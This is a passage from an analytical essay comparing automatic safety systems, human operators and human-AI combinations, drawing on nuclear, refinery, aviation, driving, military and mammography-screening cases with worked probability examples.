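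Now suppose that the alarm and the trip use the same pressure sensor, which accounts for half of the trip's failures. If the sensor misses the rise in pressure (a probability of 0.005), neither the trip nor the operator will respond. If it works, the vessel bursts only if the rest of the trip fails (also 0.005) and the operator fails too:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0055

| Protection | Average time between bursts |
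|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| Operator | 100 years |
| Automatic trip | 1,000 years |
| Both, independent | 10,000 years |
| Both, with one shared sensor | 1,800 years |

Even a perfect operator could not raise the last figure above 2,000 years. According to Chambers, HSE gives a company no credit for an operator's response if it relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or if the operator has other demands on his time. Giving no credit is a little harsh in this example, since the operator nearly doubles the time between bursts, but it is much closer to the truth than the tenfold improvement that multiplying the probabilities would give.

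The calculation also assumes that the operator can only help. Suppose he mistakenly overrides a working trip in one emergency out of 50. Even with separate sensors, the vessel would then burst about once in 480 years, twice as often as with the trip alone. The operator would make the vessel safer only if he overrode a working trip less than about once in 110 emergencies.

### The first half-hour

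Nuclear regulators try to keep operators from having to make decisions early in an accident. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, expects automatic systems to handle a fault for about 30 minutes without human help. The 30 minutes start when control room staff learn that the plant needs protection. Suppose an automatic system has enough water to cool a reactor for 50 minutes, and operators need 15 minutes to connect another supply. The design meets this expectation because 30 + 15 is less than 50. It would fail if the connection took 25 minutes, even if the operators could probably diagnose the fault in 10 minutes.

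Operators can still start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but they should not be able to turn it off while a valid signal calls for it. Their ability to step in can be valuable. In February 1983, both trip breakers at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal, and an operator shut down the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later.

The rule exists because people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and do not yet understand what is happening. Wilkins's *In a Crisis, Are Machines Better than Humans?* describes a bad case from outside the nuclear industry. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

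The choice of 30 minutes has much less support. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would vary with the plant and the accident. ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm may only need to stop the crane.

American researchers tried to base time limits on evidence. A draft US standard gave operators more time in severe accidents, on the theory that shock would slow them down. *Criteria for safety-related nuclear-power-plant operator actions* reports how 24 groups of operators handled ten emergencies in a simulator. The operators mostly responded within the time allowed, but they were not systematically slower in more severe emergencies. This is weak evidence against the theory, because operators in a simulator expect trouble and know that nobody will get hurt.

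Krois and Haas reported that experienced operators of one reactor type took six to seven times as long to respond in real events as in the simulator. They called the comparison suggestive but not conclusive. Plant logs often recorded times only to the nearest minute, and operators of another reactor type showed no such gap.

A difference between response times in simulators and in real plants could greatly change how many responses take longer than half an hour. Krois and Haas found that response times followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few responses take far longer than the typical one. Suppose that the median response in a simulator is 3 minutes, and that about two-thirds of responses take between 1.2 and 7.5 minutes. Then only 0.6 percent will take longer than half an hour in the simulator, but 29 percent will in a real plant if every response takes six times as long there.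 The evidence therefore supports a generous margin, but it doesn't show that the margin should be exactly 30 minutes. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a later edition of the American standard, provides methods for calculating and validating the time that particular manual actions need.

The NRC also considered making plants automate more of their operators' emergency actions. It estimated that this would cost $72 million and prevent 7,800 person-rem of public radiation exposure. The estimated benefit seems too low. The agency attributed 56,000 person-rem to operator errors early in an accident and assumed that plants would automate half of the operators' early actions. That should prevent nearly 28,000 person-rem, but the agency counted only 2,800, apparently because it adjusted twice for the small number of early actions operators take. It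 warned that a better analysis could change the result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. It imposed no new requirements, citing improvements in training and emergency procedures.

### Three Mile Island and Buncefield

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Automatic systems stopped the chain reaction within seconds and started the emergency cooling pumps about two minutes later. A few minutes after that, the operators cut back the flow because a gauge seemed to show too much water in the system, and they had been trained to avoid overfilling it. A light on the control panel also misled them, because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. About half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would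 have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

ONR's rule against turning off a working safety system should prevent this kind of error. But the operators were not unusually careless, since a crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake in 1977, at low power and without serious damage. Better displays and training might have prevented both errors, so Three Mile Island is stronger evidence against letting operators override emergency cooling than against operators in general.

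Automatic protection failed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England while a tank was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. According to *Buncefield*, the account by Britain's COMAH Competent Authority, the tank's level gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. Three alarms depended on the gauge, so none sounded, and the supervisors relied on alarms to know when a tank was nearly full. An independent switch should have stopped the flow at a higher level, but it was inoperable. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37. An explosion just after six injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

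The supervisor depended on the gauge, so the two were not independent safeguards, just as the operator and the trip were not independent when they shared a sensor. Tanker drivers and members of the public, who did not depend on the gauge, eventually saw the cloud of vapour and alerted the staff, who pressed the fire alarm. The alarm started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

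Both technical failures also had human causes. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The supplier had not made this clear, and the installers thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering, so they left it off. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, but supervisors often fixed the symptom without recording the fault, and the maintenance contractor never found the cause.

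A gauge that sticks this often would have been dangerous even with a working switch. The gauge stuck 14 times in 102 days, or about 50 times a year. If one in 20 of those faults would have led to an overflow without the switch, a switch that fails once in 100 demands would have let the tank overflow about once in 40 years. If the gauge had caused a fault that needed the switch only once in ten years, the same switch would have let the tank overflow once in 1,000 years.

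### Shutting down for nothing

A trip system that shuts the plant down at the slightest doubt would rarely miss a real danger, but false trips interrupt production and can cause accidents. Wilkins notes that start-ups and shutdowns remain a significant factor in refinery losses. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened during a start-up.

Whether false trips are worth the added protection depends on how common the danger is. Preventing one burst every ten years easily justifies one false trip every five years. If the danger arises only once in 10,000 years, the same system causes 2,000 false trips for each burst it prevents. If more than one in 2,000 restarts after a false trip leads to an equally bad accident, the plant would be safer without the trip. Voting can improve this balance. According to the IAEA, nuclear plants also use automatic systems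 that correct a problem before it reaches the trip limit.

Human operators make unnecessary shutdowns too, and a fair comparison should count them. But operators may also hesitate to shut down because it is expensive. Staff at Buncefield believed that two of the three pipelines had priority, because the company might have to pay a penalty if it slowed or stopped them. An automatic trip acts at its set limit regardless of the expense, though expense might influence the managers who choose that limit.

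### Missing padlocks and burning cables

The probability of failure on demand is usually calculated from the rates of random faults, such as a valve sticking, and can leave out design mistakes. Even with excellent components and frequent tests, the Buncefield switch would have been useless without its padlock. IEC 61508 is meant to prevent such mistakes by setting requirements for how engineers design, install and maintain a system. But meeting those requirements doesn't show how many mistakes remain, so the lowest probabilities, such as one failure in 100,000 demands, deserve the most suspicion. Figures for human error can also omit design mistakes if the analyst considers the operator but not the display.

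Béla Lipták, an automation consultant, wants safety automation that neither the operator nor the ordinary controls can override. In Control's *What Is the Proper Role of Automation?*, he calls this absolutely safe because if the automation stops working, the operator and the controls carry on without it. His reasoning holds if the automation fails to act, but not if it acts when it shouldn't, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

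Harold Wade objected in Control's *When to Trust the Operators* that designers cannot foresee every abnormal situation, so operators need some way to intervene. Lipták agreed that nothing should interfere with operators' response to unforeseen events. This is hard to reconcile with limits that nobody can override, because crossing a limit may be the safest response to some unforeseen emergencies.

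One such emergency happened at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Those systems were supposed to back each other up, but their cables ran close together. The operators shut down the reactor by hand, opened relief valves to lower the pressure, and pumped in water with equipment meant for normal operation. They kept the core covered and undamaged.

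Browns Ferry shows that operators can save a plant in a situation its automatic systems were not designed for. It does not show that people are safer than machines, because a person started the fire. Nobody could have calculated beforehand the chance that the operators would find another way to cool the reactor. Their success depended partly on having pumps and valves that still worked after the fire, which designers can provide without predicting the next accident.

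## Human oversight as one of the arrangements compared

Browns Ferry needed both its automatic systems and its operators, and few plants could run with only one of them. The practical choice is usually among four arrangements. A person can do the task alone, or a machine can. Under human oversight, a machine does the task while a person watches and steps in when necessary. A person can also do the task with a machine as backup, such as a car that brakes by itself if the driver fails to notice an obstacle.

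Suppose a hospital has 10,000 prescriptions to fill. A pharmacist working alone would get 100 of them wrong, and a dispensing machine working alone would get 40 wrong. Combining them could have results like these:

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Correct prescriptions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Machine watched by an alert pharmacist | 30 | 5 | 15 |
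| Machine watched by a tired pharmacist | 4 | 20 | 56 |
| Pharmacist backed by the machine | 80 | 10 | 30 |

The watched machine's results, 15 and 56, can't be calculated from the 100 and the 40 for a pharmacist and a machine working alone. They depend on how often the supervisor catches an error and how often she overrides a correct action, and the records of a pharmacist or a machine working alone contain neither figure. The harm rate therefore needs to be measured separately for each arrangement.

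Mistaken overrides matter more as the machine improves. Suppose a machine makes 40 errors in 10,000 prescriptions, and a supervisor catches half of them but spoils one correct prescription in 500. She fixes 20 errors and introduces about 20, so the total does not fall. If the manufacturer then cuts the machine's errors to 4, she fixes 2 and still introduces about 20, leaving about 22 errors instead of 4. She could still be worth having if she catches the deadly errors and introduces only trivial ones.

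### The jobs nobody could automate

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why supervising a machine is hard. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to monitor the machine. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual, but has had little practice because the machine normally does the work.

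An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. After months of only watching, the same person may overshoot and make the process oscillate. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

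Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people can, checking those decisions is what Bainbridge called an impossible task, because the operator has no good way to tell whether a particular one is right.

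She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. She concluded that the most successful automation might require the most operator training. An operator who has to step in once every five years will handle about eight real emergencies in a 40-year career.

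Bainbridge didn't estimate how much harm this causes. But if she is right, an operator's record from running a plant by hand will overstate how well that operator can take over an automated one when something goes wrong. The first generation of supervisors may also make human oversight look more effective than it will be later, because they learned their skills before the plant was automated.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, thought people were blaming automation for a fault in its design. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he described a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot corrected the resulting turn until it reached its limit. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. On another flight, an autopilot compensated for fuel leaking from one wing. The crew found the leak because the second officer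 noticed a tank emptying when it shouldn't have been, and the captain then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right.

Norman asked readers to imagine that the first officer had been flying these aircraft by hand. The officer would probably have said that he had to correct more and more, and wondered why. The autopilots made the same corrections, and moved the same controls, without drawing anyone's attention to them. Norman wanted automation that would keep the crew informed as the officer would have, or simpler automation that left them more of the work.

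His third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway. When United Airlines had captains fake a subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize and correct the problem. So people are not always good at supervising other people either, and a fair comparison should account for that.

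Norman and Bainbridge disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bainbridge had also warned that automatic control can hide a failure until it is beyond control, and she wanted machines to fail obviously. Better feedback would have warned the China Airlines crew sooner, but it would not have given them more practice flying by hand. Norman also admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide the right feedback, and cited adding more alarms as a good example of how not to do it.

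Joost de Winter, who studies how people work with automation, argued in 2019 that his field had exaggerated these pitfalls, and admitted doing so himself. He was replying to Hancock, who had called people "magnificently disqualified" for supervising automated cars. De Winter thought the belief that people are poor monitors came from laboratory tasks designed to be hard. In the best-known one, people watched a light move around a circle of 100 lamps and had to notice when it jumped two places instead of one. In a 1963 experiment, people spent 100 minutes listening for a hiss against background noise. They missed about 70 percent of the hisses that were 0.6 decibels louder than the noise, but only about 1 percent of those that were 2.1 decibels louder.

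These results suggest that the dispute depends partly on how noticeable a machine's failures are. A person can respond to a clear warning after an hour of boredom, but may not notice a control wheel turning a few degrees.

De Winter also pointed out that a driver who fails to see a stationary obstacle will hit it if he is driving by hand, but if he is supervising automation, he will hit it only if the automation fails too. Suppose a driver misses one obstacle in 10,000 by hand, and the automation misses one in 1,000. If they fail independently, he could miss one in ten while supervising, a thousand times as many as by hand, and the car would hit no more obstacles than when he drove it himself. This is a strong argument for tolerating some inattention, including the slower reactions that simulator studies found with cruise control. But if he stops looking at the road altogether, the car will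 hit one obstacle in 1,000, ten times as many as when he drove by hand.

### Trusting the machine too much

In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the crash as an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence against it. A person can show this bias by failing to act because the machine gave no warning, or by following the machine when it is wrong.

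Inexperience doesn't fully explain it. Shortly before the crash, Tesla's president wrote that Autopilot made him so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The federal road safety agency later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and to suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

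The US Army's Patriot missile system shows the second form of the bias. It was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. In two of them it misclassified allied aircraft, and three people died in total. In some of the incidents the system could not fire without human approval, and an operator approved an attack on a wrongly identified target. Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot crews had trained with rote drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system. Although the crews were formally supervising the system, they added little protection against its mistakes.

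Aircraft makers have chosen different arrangements, and none has proved clearly safer. An Airbus normally prevents the pilot from exceeding certain limits, while a Boeing warns the pilot but allows it. Kahn and colleagues consider both approaches safe when a manufacturer applies them consistently. The Airbus approach did not prevent the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice made the speed readings inconsistent, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. A stall warning sounded, but there were so many other alerts that the pilots had trouble recognizing what was happening. Some analysts also suspected that reliance on automation had eroded the pilots' skills, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

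Something went wrong in all of these cases, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does, or how many accidents the supervisors prevented. People can also trust a machine too little, as at Three Mile Island, where operators turned off cooling that the reactor needed.

### Hotel reviews and birds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It reports them as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

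Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. But the combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a *g* of −0.23. A company that only compares people with and without AI would miss this second result.

Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

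They illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

We can estimate how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. If people and the AI make errors independently, exactly one of them will be right about 48 percent of the time for hotel reviews and 36 percent of the time for birds. If people also kept every answer on which they and the AI agreed, they must have chosen correctly in about 60 percent of these cases for reviews and 86 percent for birds. If they had always deferred to the AI, they would have been right in 69 percent of these cases for reviews.

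A newer analysis found the same pattern with generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search the literature and extract the data. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experimenters had not tested the AI alone. The team checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody has found.

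Both analyses may slightly overestimate the penalty for combining a person with an AI, because picking the better performer after seeing the results favors whichever one was lucky. If the two are equal and each measurement has a random error of 0.2 standard deviations, the better of the two measurements will be about 0.11 standard deviations too high on average. This bias shrinks when one is clearly better, so it can't easily explain the large loss in experiments where the AI performed better than the person.

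These findings do not show that removing supervisors would make plants or cars safer. In more than 95 percent of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, which is closer to a person using a tool than to a person watching a machine act. Few experiments assigned each side in advance the parts of the work it did best. In the 2024 analysis, three such experiments showed a promising but statistically uncertain gain, and the 2026 analysis also linked division of labor to better results. The experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality, but a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy may still prevent a rare disaster.

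### A hundred thousand mammograms

A Swedish trial called MASAI, much larger than most of these experiments, tested a new arrangement for reading mammograms. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the new arrangement, software scored each one from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

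Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one arrangement or the other, so the two groups should have had nearly the same risk of cancer. Random assignment avoids the problem that undermined the comparisons of cruise control and of Tesla's system, in which drivers chose when to use the machine.

The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93 in groups of about 53,000. The confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so chance could explain the difference. But it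 rules out an increase of more than 20 percent, which was the condition the team had set beforehand for accepting the new arrangement.

Screening with the software found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Both arrangements correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. The software also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. This reduction matters for safety as well as cost if radiologists use the time saved to see other patients sooner.

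The higher detection rate is hard to interpret. With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, an increase of 1.4, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have shown up before the next screening. Some would have appeared later, and finding them early may have helped, but others might never have caused harm. The panel saw a sign of real benefit in the fact that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

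MASAI compared the new arrangement with what patients would otherwise have received, which is the comparison a health service needs. But both groups had radiologists, so the trial can't show how much they added to the software. Its results also don't apply to every way of combining software and radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the software acted as an independent third reader and the radiologists didn't see its results. Keeping the results from them prevents automation bias during the first reading, but it also means the software can't save them any reading.

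### A correct display and 290 deaths

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off toward it from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's AEGIS system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, had recorded the airliner climbing steadily, but a crew member had reported several times that it was descending.

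According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the consoles of both the crew member and the captain's air defense adviser would have shown the altitude rising. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the crew member might have expected an attack so strongly that his mind rejected what the console showed.

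The equipment contributed too, because the large screen the captain used could not show altitude. The crew had also identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter, partly because they received an identification signal of the kind Iranian F-14s used. That signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had pointed the receiver at the airport and it didn't follow the airliner automatically. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that AEGIS had performed as designed, but he recommended redesigning its displays so that a captain could see the crucial information in one place.

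Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gunboat battle and letting an airliner fly into it, and he found that the captain had acted reasonably. In reaching these judgments, the military was reviewing its own officers and equipment. Henry Spencer wrote in the RISKS Digest that a safer route for the airliner, a more skeptical crew or better equipment, among other things, could have prevented the disaster, and he asked which one's absence was to blame.

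The case doesn't show that the machine would have done better alone. Kahn and colleagues write that AEGIS correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but according to Crowe it could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to do that. AEGIS also had a mode in which it fired automatically at anything that met set criteria, and an aircraft that flew toward the ship and didn't answer warnings might have met them. Other crews may have read the situation better. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* said that two American frigates nearby had reported the airliner flying level or climbing, though those crews did not have to decide whether to fire.

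In a safety comparison, all 290 deaths count against the whole arrangement, a crew making decisions with the help of AEGIS. Classifying the disaster as only human error or only computer failure makes the other part of the arrangement look better than it was. Dividing the blame still helps in deciding what to fix. Showing altitude on the large screen, for example, would probably have been easier than training every sailor to stay calm in battle.

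### Who saved whom

Supporters of human oversight point to cases where people prevented disasters, such as when the second officer noticed the fuel leak. These cases should count, but so should those where a machine prevented an accident, such as when an emergency brake stops a car while the driver is looking away. Counting either kind requires estimating what would have happened without the intervention.

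Suppose a car with a supervising driver covers a million miles and has 5 crashes. The driver takes over 50 times. Engineers replay each takeover in a simulator and find that 10 prevented a crash, 2 caused one, and 38 made no difference. Without the driver, the car would have had about 5 + 10 − 2 = 13 crashes over the same distance. Someone who ignored the takeovers would predict 5, and someone who assumed that all 48 takeovers that didn't cause a crash had prevented one would predict 5 + 48 − 2 = 51.

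The supervised car's crash rate already reflects the crashes its driver prevented, so subtracting them again would count them twice. Those prevented crashes matter when we estimate how the car would perform without the driver. The same method works for a person backed by a machine. We replay each emergency braking and count the crashes it prevented and any it caused, such as when a car behind ran into the braking car.

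A rescue should earn less credit if the rescuer helped to create the danger. A driver who follows too closely and then brakes skilfully to avoid a crash has only made up for his own mistake. The autopilot on the leaking aircraft kept it level but also hid the leak. If the replay leaves out how the danger arose, the operator with the most rescues may be the one who gets into trouble most often. The replay should therefore begin early enough to include this, for the same reason that Koopman wanted to judge the Waymo car's approach to the school as well as its braking.

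The best drivers prevent many dangers so early that no incident is recorded. They drop back from a truck with a loose load, or avoid a street where children are playing. Records from human-driven vehicles therefore leave out situations that people know to avoid but that a machine might drive into. Koopman calls this gap the human filter pitfall in *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019). An engineer who tests a machine only on situations from these records could miss some of the dangers it will face.

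Drivers also hide vehicle faults by coping with them. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists real malfunctions such as unintended acceleration, slow brakes and failed headlights. In a fully autonomous car, the machine has to handle these. Suppose a type of brake responds late 100 times and human drivers avoid a crash in 99 of them, so the brake's record shows one crash. A machine that avoids a crash in only 90 of them will have ten crashes with the same brake, even if it drives better than people when everything works. Engineers can look for such problems by deliberately causing the malfunctions on a test track.

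Records from automated vehicles will have gaps too, because machines avoid some dangers that people don't. If a city hands its buses back to human drivers after years of automatic operation, the buses' good record will understate the dangers those drivers face, and the drivers will be out of practice.
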